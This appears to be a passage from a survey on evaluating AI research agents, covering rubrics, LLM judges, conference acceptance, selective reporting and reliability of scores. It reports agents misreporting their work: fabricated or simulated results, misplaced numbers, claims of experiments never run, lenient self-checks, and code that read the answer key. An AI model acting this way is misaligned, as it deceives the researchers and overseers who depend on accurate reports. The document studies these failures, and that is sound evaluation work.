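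One direction is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. About half of the 15 directions are exploratory in this way, while others involve improving an existing method. The agent receives the original paper with its code and data, plus a specification of what it must keep fixed, what it may choose and what an acceptable paper must contain. It therefore knows much more about what would count as an answer than the agents in the shadow evaluations did. By the definitions used here, these tasks fall between a fixed goal and an open question.

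Claude Opus 5 drafted the specifications and rubrics from the scientists' proposals, and the scientists then made 112 edits. One draft specified an improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions. In the final version, the strongest outcome is success on at least four of the five, using no more than half the measurements that rival methods need on each.

#### The three gates

The conditions become questions in a rubric, and the questions belong to three gates:

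- **Integrity.** The paper must be honest about the work. For example, its numbers must trace to the logs, and its description of the method must match the code.
- **Completeness.** The submission must include everything the specification requires, such as a plan written before the evaluation and a training log for each random seed.
- **Sufficiency.** The work must meet the scientist's conditions for success.

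The score for gate k is

p_k = (questions passed in gate k) / (all questions in gate k).

A submission passes a gate only if p_k = 1, and it is valid only if it passes all three gates. GPT-6 Astra judged every submission four times with access to the paper, code and logs. A question counted as passed if it passed in at least three of the four judgments.

Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, which gave 135 submissions. Of these, 21 passed the integrity gate, one of the 21 was also complete, and none passed the sufficiency gate.

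| Agent | Submissions passing integrity (of 15) | Integrity questions passed | Other questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 74.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.7% | 51.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 52.9% |
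| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 44.3% |

The zero at the end is less informative than it looks, because a submission fails a gate if it fails a single question. It has to answer roughly 60 questions on completeness and sufficiency. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of passing each one, it would pass all 60 only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). Failures cluster in practice, so this is a rough guide, but even a very good agent would rarely pass every question. When Lee and colleagues lowered the threshold to 90% of the questions, GPT-6 Astra passed the sufficiency gate on four problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5 on three each.

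The judge found the required files or records inadequate in 128 submissions, whereas 83 missed a scientific target. Nobody can check work without these records, but missing records don't show that an agent was unable to do the research.

#### How the agents decided that they had finished

Lee and colleagues set no time limit. They restarted each agent whenever it stopped, for up to five rounds, until it judged its submission complete. Most agents made that judgment far too soon. The most successful agent, GPT-6 Astra, ran for a median of only 1.3 hours.

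The team read the records of 64 runs closely and found overly lenient self-checking in 58 of them. In one run, Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program that checked its progress against the schedule instead of the plan. The program reported that all 41 scheduled experiments were complete, and Fable 5 kept relying on it in later reviews even though four planned experiments had never run.

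In 34 of the runs, the agent knew that it had missed a requirement but described the shortfall or accepted a weaker solution instead of fixing it. For example, after many attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that its method missed the efficiency target and did worse than the baseline on three other materials, but it still went on to write the paper. This is much like the early retreat in the shadow evaluations, but here the agents had written conditions for success, so not knowing what the graders wanted can't fully explain the behaviour.

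More time alone probably wouldn't have helped. Lee and colleagues found no meaningful difference in the share of questions passed between an agent's longer and shorter runs.

### Numbers from the wrong experiment

The judge failed 114 submissions on integrity, for reasons that sound like widespread fabrication. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent hadn't completed. Many submissions had more than one of these faults. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) re-examined the judgments and the agents' files to find out where the false numbers came from.

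They took numerical claims from 18 submissions and tried to trace each one by hand. They found 53 numbers without proper support. Of these, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and the other six were not in the files at all. The first group made up 81% of the unsupported numbers after a correction for how the claims were sampled. In one paper, the agent reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the score of its proposed method. In another, the only match for a multiplier of 1.57 was a log line giving the time taken by one step.

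In most of the other integrity failures that Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe, the agent also did real work but reported it incorrectly. In one paper, the agent reported 400 passes through the training data, but the logs showed 320. In another, it reported ten random seeds but had used nine. The judge almost never found hard-coded results.

A real number in the wrong place misleads a reader as badly as an invented one, and the files don't show whether the agent made the mistake knowingly. But a misplaced number is harder for a simple program to catch. One that checks whether a number appears anywhere in the agent's files accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers.

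Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a better one, which compares the words around a number in the paper with the label on each matching value in the files:

score = (words in common) / (√(words in either) × √(words around the number)).

Suppose there are nine relevant words around a number and four in the label, and three words appear in both. That makes ten different words, so the score is 3 / (√10 × √9), or about 0.32. The program accepts the number if its score is at least 0.12 and ten slightly altered numbers all score lower. Of the 85 labelled claims it accepted, 78 were correct. But it accepts only about a third of the correct numbers, so a number it doesn't accept may well be right.

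These findings come from a single benchmark, and the two people who labelled the claims belonged to the research team. A number missing from the files may not be invented, since the agent could have calculated it without saving the result. Still, the evidence is fairly strong that misplaced numbers were the more common problem in these papers.

The team also had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions with the same rubric. It passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models last. Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the difference between companies was not statistically significant. The count of 21 honest submissions out of 135 therefore depends considerably on which model judged them.

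### MLR-Bench and the general-purpose judge

In the earlier approach, a language model graded the papers with a general rubric instead of one written for each question. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) collected 201 topics from workshops at three leading machine learning conferences. An agent receives a workshop's description, picks one of its topics, comes up with an idea, and carries it through to a finished paper. It therefore has more freedom than the agents in the shadow evaluations and makes many of the choices that a self-directed task would require. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each score the paper from 1 to 10 on clarity, novelty, soundness, significance and overall quality, and the benchmark averages their scores.

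The abstract reports that coding agents produce fabricated or invalidated results, giving 80% of cases as an example. Chen and colleagues used most of the 201 topics only to test ideas and research proposals, and chose ten by hand for the experiments. The 80% figure is based on only those ten, eight of which had such results. The agent was Claude Code running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now far behind the best models. According to the LLM judges, the reported results in those eight cases came from synthesised or placeholder data.

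Further checks support the judges' finding. Chen and colleagues found in the record of one such run that the agent had failed to get its experiment working and had generated simulated results instead. It did this sort of thing even when its instructions explicitly forbade it. In another analysis, people checked the judges' evidence and confirmed fabricated results in more than half of the ten papers from each of two systems. They saw only the cases the judges had flagged, so they could dismiss false alarms but were unlikely to find fabrication the judges had missed.

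This failure is worse than most of those in *Into the Unknown*, where agents usually ran the experiments and then reported them wrongly. The improvement may be real, but the tasks, instructions and methods of checking also differ, so the two rates aren't comparable.

To validate the judge, Chen and colleagues asked ten experienced reviewers to score the same papers. A judge's scores differed from a person's by about as much as two people's scores differed from each other, and a statistical test found no significant difference. But with so few papers, the test could easily have missed one. The two models also disagreed sharply when they compared the benchmark's own agent with The AI Scientist v2 on overall quality:

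| System | Gemini's score | Claude's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 4.25 |
| MLR-Agent | 2.2 | 5.7 | 3.95 |

The two judges each rated a different system clearly higher, so the averages make the systems look almost equal. Claude gave the higher rating to the system that used Claude Code for its experiments, so it may have favoured work by its own model, but one comparison can't establish that.

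### What each kind of grader could detect

Access to the agent's files was most useful for detecting false results. In Chen and colleagues' study, the human reviewers mainly read the papers and noticed only results that looked implausible, such as a score of 0.65 for random guessing instead of the expected 0.5. The LLM judge could inspect the code and found more false results. The authors who graded the shadow evaluations were experts on their questions, but they would also have struggled to detect a plausible false number. The evaluation team relied on its own inspection of the logs to rule out such numbers.

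Even a judge with access to every file can check only part of a submission. The rubrics for *Into the Unknown* contain about 2.4 questions per submission on whether numbers can be traced, and these mostly concern the headline results. Opus 5.5 did well on these questions, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program could confirm only 14% of the numbers in Opus 5.5's papers, compared with 76% for GPT-6 Astra. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that the judge checked the few numbers that Opus 5.5 had reported correctly and missed problems elsewhere.

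Originality was easier for the authors to judge. Nguyen could name the earlier work that the drift agent's test resembled, and knew from experience that the internal signals the agent had tried don't work. The general-purpose judges in MLR-Bench gave finished papers about 7 out of 10 for novelty. These scores are hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' own conclusion that many of the papers combined existing methods superficially.

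A rubric written for one question falls somewhere in between. Lee and colleagues tested theirs by having the scientists read three agents' papers without knowing which agent wrote each one, then comparing the scientists' criticisms with the judge's answers.

| What the scientists assessed | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met the stated direction | 41 | 100% | 100% |
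| Major weaknesses a reviewer would raise | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% |

The rubric worked best for the conditions the scientists had written down, and worst for the quality of the science. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new method. The rubric included questions on this, but the judge passed the paper because it compared its method with several others in detail. The scientist didn't dispute that the paper made these comparisons, but didn't think they explained anything.

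The perfect agreement in the first row shows only that the judge recognised faults the scientists had found. None of the papers passed, so the comparison can't show whether the judge would recognise a good one. The shadow evaluations have the same limitation. Evaluators could test this by mixing in good papers by human researchers, without telling the graders which were which.

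## Research in which the agent chooses the question

In a self-directed task, the agent chooses the research question instead of being given one, so graders must also judge whether the question was worth asking. No one has a settled method for this. Most projects let people make part of the choice or leave the judgment to conference reviewers.

### What people still decide

Research is strictly self-directed only if the agent makes every decision from the question onwards and nobody selects the best results before the evaluator scores them. Very few published tests meet this standard. People can set a field and a budget without violating it, but they usually also prescribe the output. This is most often a conference paper, a format that favours questions likely to give a publishable result in the time available. Selecting the results matters even more, because if an agent writes thirty papers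 and a person submits the three most interesting, that person has done much of the work of judging which questions were worth pursuing.

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, came close to strict self-direction. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a short statement of scope, which ranged from a narrow topic to a whole field, and told them to make real, correct and useful progress without stopping, but supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had worked on five areas of optimization theory and the physical sciences, producing short notes, formal proofs and paper-length drafts. In a sixth area they suggested laboratory experiments, which remain untested. A proof checker can verify the formal proofs, but not whether the theorems were worth proving. Gusev and Bernal Neira released the output unedited, so readers can see the failures too. They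 estimate that a full review would take them months, and the experiment has no score until somebody does one.

Other evaluations guide the choice more closely. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* has agents come up with an idea, but gives them written guidelines for this stage and each later one.

Scientists who use AI don't usually leave the choice of question entirely to it either. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked the model what to investigate when they were exploring directions, but when developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the question or idea themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. A self-directed task therefore reflects a still uncommon way of working, though forecasts of automated AI research often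 assume it.

### Acceptance as the score

In 2024, the company Sakana AI published The AI Scientist, a system that proposed ideas, ran experiments and wrote papers, but started from code templates that people had written. Its developers graded the papers with an LLM reviewer that scored them as a conference might. The system is now mainly of historical interest, but it established the practice of grading the finished paper.

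Its successor, The AI Scientist-v2, did not need the templates. According to Kirgis and colleagues, its developers submitted three of its manuscripts for double-blind review at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed in advance. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, and they usually have a lower bar for acceptance than the conference itself.

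Intology went further, reporting that the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper from its system Zochi. Kirgis and colleagues give two accounts of the human involvement. Their main text limits it to preparing the manuscript, while their summary table adds internal review and the rebuttal, in which authors answer the reviewers' criticisms. The difference matters because a good rebuttal can change a reviewer's score. If people helped write the rebuttal, the acceptance is partly a result of their work.

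Conference acceptance became the score for self-directed research because such research has no answer key and a system's developers are poor judges of its work. Conferences already have reviewers, who apply the same standard to human researchers and needn't know that an AI wrote the paper. Acceptance is also easy for outsiders to understand because it sounds like a clear threshold, whereas a rubric score of 59% needs a lot of explanation.

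Acceptance is a single verdict on a paper's question, experiments and writing, so it is weak evidence of how well the agent chose the question. A clearly written paper can be accepted despite a dull question, and a paper with an excellent question can be rejected because its experiments are weak. Reviewers also can't be expected to find hidden errors. NeurIPS, for example, instructs them to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. Because two committees often decide differently about the same paper, a weak paper has some chance of acceptance.

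### How selective reporting inflates the result

That chance becomes a serious problem when a developer can submit many papers cheaply. If each paper has a probability p of acceptance, the probability that reviewers accept at least one of n papers is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose p, the chance that a conference accepts any one paper, is 10%. With three submissions, the chance of at least one acceptance is 27%, and with twenty it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A much better system, with a 50% chance per paper, reaches about the same 88% with only three submissions. If both developers announce only that a conference accepted a paper by their AI, readers can't tell the two systems apart.

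The calculation assumes that the outcomes are independent. Papers from one system probably share weaknesses and so tend to fail together, which would put the real chance of at least one acceptance below 88%. But developers can also revise a rejected paper and submit it elsewhere, which raises the chance. Kirgis and colleagues note more generally that developers can report their acceptances without ever disclosing the failed attempts.

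Sakana AI's result is more informative than an announcement of the acceptance alone, because readers know that three papers were submitted. But with one acceptance in three, the 95% confidence interval for the true acceptance rate runs from about 1% to 91%. The rate for submitted papers may also differ from the rate for every paper the system could have written.

An acceptance rate based on submissions can leave out projects that failed before submission. *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet* reports on a system of six agents, built with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code, that worked on four research ideas in machine learning. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth became a paper that passed both AI and human review at Agents4Science 2025. The system's acceptance rate is presumably one out of one by submissions, but somebody deciding whether to give it a project needs the rate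 by projects, which is one out of four.

An acceptance at Agents4Science can't be compared directly with one at ICLR or ACL, because papers there compete with other AI-written papers and AI does part of the reviewing. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen et al., 2025) describes the conference as the first with AI agents as both primary authors and reviewers.

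### A community of 936 agents

A study can avoid selective reporting by counting everything its agents produce. The largest attempt is the preprint *A Society of AI Scientists*. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, credits it to Samuel Schmidgall, Rehaan Ahmad and 41 co-authors and dates it to 19 November 2026. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents in 35 human-run laboratories wrote 936 studies. The manuscripts, code, data, reviews and chat logs are public.

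*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes in detail which decisions were made by people and which by agents. People set up the hardware, budgets and research topics, and were not supposed to write code, debug or edit papers. The agents, about two-thirds of which ran on Claude models, decided what to study within their topics and how to study it. They exchanged around 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms that they created. They also reviewed one another's work, and in the final week one laboratory founded a journal. The study is one of the closest to self-direction in machine learning, but a topic can be much narrower than a field, and how much choice it leaves depends on how the operator worded it.

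#### How the study judged correctness

Most of the experiments trained or probed open-weight language models of at most 14 billion parameters, small enough for others to rerun. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to their output files. Agents audited some of the studies by recalculating the headline findings from the saved files, and they reproduced every claim they tested. This is good evidence that the reported numbers matched the files, but it doesn't show that the experiments supported the conclusions. Mismatches between numbers and files were a common failure in *Into the Unknown*.

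The journal's results show how much a review depends on what the reviewer can see. Its AI referees, who read only the text, produced 1,408 reviews for $52.65. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The corrected versions disclosed the limitation, and the referees treated the disclosure much like the original flaw, so their objection was nearly useless for telling whether the authors had dealt with the problem.

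When a credit outage stopped the referees, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions. In 15 minutes it found that the code in all three did not match the claims. One program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key, and another script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Less than two minutes after the editor's warning, a different agent checked its own submission, found leaked benchmark answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

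In another test, a guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. The results overturned the paper's main conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major (49%) and 24 of the 120 they had called minor (20%). The referees could apparently tell, to some extent, which criticisms were serious.

The agents were better at calculating results than at interpreting them. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated the result as proof that there was no effect. This is a basic error, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. In one case, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which occur when a program sends too many requests to a server, and described the pattern as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Many agents ran on the same families of models, so reviewers could make the same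 mistakes as authors.

#### How the study judged novelty

The first comparison matched 202 of the agents' studies with 202 human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models rated the full texts from 1 to 10 without being told who had written them. The agents' papers scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour and 2.08 higher for keeping their claims in line with the evidence. The human papers scored 0.39 higher for novelty and 0.30 higher for significance.

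Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that agents in the study produced more rigorous research than humans but far fewer novel concepts. The claim about rigour needs qualifying, because Maier notes that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories didn't differ significantly from the human ones. Most of the advantage may therefore reflect a procedure that human researchers could also adopt.

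The ratings are also questionable. The same study tested 21 configurations of text-only LLM judges, and all failed a simple check against text with its words scrambled. The two Gemini judges also read only text, so the 0.39-point gap in their ratings is weak evidence about novelty in either direction.

The second comparison found a much larger difference. The agents' most popular subject was continual learning, the study of how models can learn new things without forgetting old ones. The researchers compared 125 of the agents' studies on this subject with 166 papers accepted at major conferences in 2025 and 2026.

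| Share of papers that | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

In most of their studies, the agents diagnosed a problem in a test environment they had built themselves and stopped there. When agents and humans asked the same question, only the humans turned the answer into a method or benchmark that the field could use.

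These numbers probably exaggerate the gap. The human papers were selected by a process that favors new methods and better results, while the agents' studies included everything they finished. The agents also worked in a community that gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, and only 22.6% of their studies reported support for the main hypothesis. A fairer comparison would include every human project on continual learning, even the abandoned ones, but nobody has a list of those. Selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference between 20% and 90%, especially since the agents had twelve weeks and could build on one another's results.

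The agents did little to build on one another's work. Chains of citations among their papers were no deeper than in a random baseline. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores clustered around an early leader and explored less, much as the weak-to-strong agents did when nobody assigned them directions. Running many agents therefore doesn't guarantee a wide range of questions.

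### Scoring the choice of question by itself

An evaluator can avoid some of these difficulties by asking only for a proposal. The agent then chooses a question and plans a study, and graders judge the plan before anyone spends money on experiments.

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) present SnyderBench, a test of research in political economy. They asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model tried 15 times, and more than 260 of the proposals were usable. As examples of good taste, the models received summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading researcher in the field. Graders, some of them LLMs and others PhD candidates in American politics, then compared a model's proposal with a condensed paper by Snyder, without knowing which was which. They judged which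 design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which study would teach more about something important.

The models' research designs improved sharply. Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but the designs of nearly all the frontier models that the two companies released from January 2026 onwards beat Snyder's. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, even though such states differ in many other ways. The newer models looked for natural experiments, in which circumstances outside the researcher's control divide people or places almost at random. But graders still found the new models' questions substantially less valuable than Snyder's.

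This second result is hard to interpret because the human graders showed no consistent agreement about the value of questions. An average preference can exist without such agreement. Suppose that two graders each prefer Snyder's question in 70% of pairs, but in unrelated sets of pairs. They will agree on 58% of the pairs (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), which is the rate expected by chance. The graders would then have a real overall preference for Snyder's questions, but their verdicts on any particular question would be unreliable. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a question is a meaningful concept in their field. It may also be that the concept is meaningful, but PhD candidates can't judge quality reliably from a short summary.

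The comparison set the models' ordinary attempts against highly cited papers from Snyder's long career, which put the models at a disadvantage. But their designs also had an advantage over the published ones, because nobody had to carry them out. A plan can look convincing and still fail because the necessary records don't exist.

#### The claim that AI research taste exceeds the experts'

Hall and Myers contrast their findings with a claim that AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds an expert baseline. The claim goes back to *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measured something narrower. *TasteVal* defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but its benchmark fixes the problem and measures only the other two abilities. The paper lists this omission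 among its limitations.

TasteVal has eight tasks from AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test describes experiments in words, and the same separate coding agent carries them out in every run. This keeps programming skill from affecting the result. The model sees its validation score after each submission, and the aim is the highest possible score on hidden test data, so these are fixed-metric tasks by the definitions used here. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, had at least two of them attempt each task under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt as the baseline.

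The main result is a ratio of computing time:

compute multiplier = (time the expert needs to reach a score) / (time the model needs to reach it).

If the expert's final score took 40 GPU-hours and the model reached it after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier measures how quickly a model reaches the expert's score, and for the best models it has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the expert's, regardless of computing time, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration.

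| | SnyderBench | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Field | American politics | AI research and development |
| Who chooses the question | The model | The evaluators |
| What the model produces | A written proposal | Successive experiments and a final submission |
| Human comparison | Published papers by one leading researcher | Best attempt by at least two experts on each task |
| Grader | LLMs and PhD candidates | A scoring program |
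| Result for the best models | Better designs, less valuable questions | The expert's score in less than half the computing time |

The two findings are compatible. Both suggest that the newest models plan studies at least as well as strong human researchers when the question is already settled, and only SnyderBench tested whether models can choose a question. TasteVal's evidence on planning is better in one respect, because the experiments were actually run, but its details are less favorable to the models. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another seed, while the strongest experts first measured how much results varied between runs and ignored any gain smaller than that variation.

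Jaffe and Sherburn also tried a version of four tasks in which the model had no validation data and didn't know how its work would be scored. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had not attempted the harder version. The models usually built their own test sets. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected the graders to use, whereas Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

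To look for new ideas, the team had a model classify 540 of the submissions. None contained a structural component absent from the literature, but neither did the experts' submissions, so the result reflects the tasks as much as the models. A fixed problem with a clear score seems to reward good combinations of known methods, for experts and models alike.

#### Judging proposals and counting citations

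An agent that chooses its own question also has to recognise which of its ideas are good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tests this by asking models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. A system built on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals. Ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, a researcher's preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence. The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs for which a confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that experts agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and the other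 models did no better than chance.

A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that the researchers could discuss and revise their judgments while the models could not. The team confirmed this but thought it more principled to vary how much reasoning the models did. The objection has some force, because Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, and a discussion between models might have helped too. In the researchers' recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements involved one researcher misreading the proposal, which a colleague can point out. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, so there was no mistake for discussion to correct.

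Expert preferences may also be a biased guide to good questions. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. They favoured ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. An agent trained to please such graders would learn to propose safe extensions of their work. LLM judges didn't solve the problem, since they agreed only weakly with the scientists.

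Citations offer a score that needs no panel of experts. TastyBench, described in *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, ranks papers by citation velocity,

V(t) = dC / dt,

where C is the number of citations a paper has received by time t. Its developers took 200 papers on reinforcement learning for language models from early 2024, each with at least 20 citations, and measured how quickly the citations accumulated over the first 15 months. Anyone who repeats the count should get nearly the same ranking. But the measure favours methods that other researchers can quickly reuse, as its developers acknowledge, and an important negative result might score poorly. It also works only for questions that somebody has already investigated and published. To score an agent's new question this way, evaluators would have to carry out the research, publish it and wait more than a year, and the score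 would then depend on the quality of the experiments as well as the question.

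## How reliable the scores are

An agent's score might change if somebody repeated an evaluation. Two people who grade the same paper often disagree, though they should get the same number if they count its citations on the same day. The agent might also do better or worse work on another run, and other tasks might suit it better or worse.

### Three sources of error

To measure these effects separately, evaluators have to repeat one part of the evaluation at a time. They can regrade a submission, rerun an agent on the same task, or add tasks. Suppose an agent attempts n tasks m times each, and j graders each grade every submission once. The error variance of the agent's average score, which is the square of its standard error, is then roughly

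T/n + R/(nm) + G/(nmj) + L/j.

T is the variance in the agent's performance across tasks, and R is the variance between its runs on the same task. G is the unpredictable part of a grader's verdict on a single submission, and L is the variance between graders in how lenient they are towards this agent overall.

Suppose the corresponding standard deviations are 20, 15, 10 and 8 points. With 15 tasks, one run of each and one grader, the standard error is 10.6 points. Doubling the number of tasks reduces it to 9.4, while adding a second grader reduces it to 8.8, because extra tasks don't reduce the error from a grader who consistently favors the agent. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on benchmarks scored by LLM judges, calls running more items "futile" against this kind of error. If a grader is equally generous to every agent, the scores rise but the ranking stays the same.

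Scores can depend heavily on the choice of judge. On a benchmark that tests whether a model's replies are safe, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes 43.8% of the variance in ratings to which model did the judging, and another 16.7% to judges disagreeing about particular replies. Spending the same budget on fewer items and more judges lowered the standard error by 9%. These percentages may not apply to grading research, which is a different task from rating the safety of short replies.

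The best measurements of variation between runs come from software repair, where automated tests grade the work. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran 12 agent configurations ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The variation persisted at temperature 0, a setting that removes deliberate randomness from the model's word choice. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time.

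That agent's score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If the 500 tasks are a random sample of all such tasks, the full standard error of a single run's score is √(0.344 × 0.656 / 500), or 2.1 points. Variation between runs and the choice of tasks each contribute about half of the variance. Averaging ten runs would reduce the standard error only to about 1.6 points, because the tasks would still be the same. With 20 tasks, a more typical number for a research benchmark, a single run's score would have a standard error of about 11 points.

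The main source of error in the scores depends on how open-ended the task is. In a fixed-metric task with a verifier, grading adds almost no error, so variation between runs is the main problem when comparing agents on the benchmark's own tasks. On PostTrainBench, for example, one agent's function-calling scores had a standard deviation of almost 18 points. The choice of tasks also becomes important when people draw conclusions about research in general.

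The main weakness of evaluations with fixed goals is that they have too few tasks. ResearchGym had five, and InnovationEval had only one technique for agents to match. Graders' decisions also affect the scores. Owen and Bye's rules on running time and scope reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's result from 35% to 15%. Even if those decisions had been perfect, Owen and Bye would still have had only one comparison.

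For open questions, the grader is probably the largest source of error, unless the evaluation has only a couple of questions. In a sample of submissions from *Into the Unknown*, replacing the judge doubled the number that passed the integrity gate. The grader is probably the largest source of error in self-directed research too. The researchers who scored proposals for TASTE agreed barely more often than chance before discussing them. Self-directed research also has no fixed set of tasks to average over, so an agent's performance varies when it picks a good question on one run and a dull one on the next.

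This ranking is tentative for the more open tasks because hardly anyone has measured how much an agent's results on them vary from run to run. Lee and colleagues collected one submission from each agent on each problem. Evaluators can't tell from a single run whether an agent is bad at a problem or was unlucky.

### Reliability as a share of variance

Psychologists who study tests usually express reliability as a ratio:

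reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance).

True variance is how much the graded work really differs in quality. A reliability of 1 means that every difference between scores is real, and 0 means that every difference is error. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, recommends a ratio of this form when the scores are meant for ranking.

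Reliability depends on the agents being compared as well as on the grader. Suppose a grader's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the agents' true abilities have a standard deviation of 20 points, reliability is 400 / (400 + 100), or 0.8. If their abilities have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the same grader's reliability is 0.2. A benchmark can therefore reliably separate old models from new ones and still be nearly useless for ranking the three best.

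Averaging several graders helps because the true variance stays the same while the error variance shrinks. If one grader has reliability r, the reliability of the average of k graders is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which follows from dividing the error variance by k in the definition above. With r = 0.5, the average score has a reliability of 0.67 with two graders and 0.75 with three, and nine are needed to reach 0.9. The scores that three experts gave research ideas for InsightPro had an average correlation of 0.57, so by this formula their average score had a reliability of about 0.80.

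The formula assumes that the graders make independent errors, which is rarely true of repeated calls to one language model. Suppose that half the variance in a model's scores comes from real differences in the work being graded, 40% comes from the model's fixed preferences, and 10% changes from call to call. Averaging four calls raises reliability from 0.50 to only 0.54, because the preferences are the same each time. Averaging four models with unrelated preferences raises it to 0.80.

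### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS has twice tested how reliable its reviewers are. In 2014 the organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees, and in 2021 the organisers repeated the experiment with many more papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analysed the 2014 results, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reported those from 2021.

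| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two complete reviews | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on acceptance | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Acceptances that the other committee would have rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

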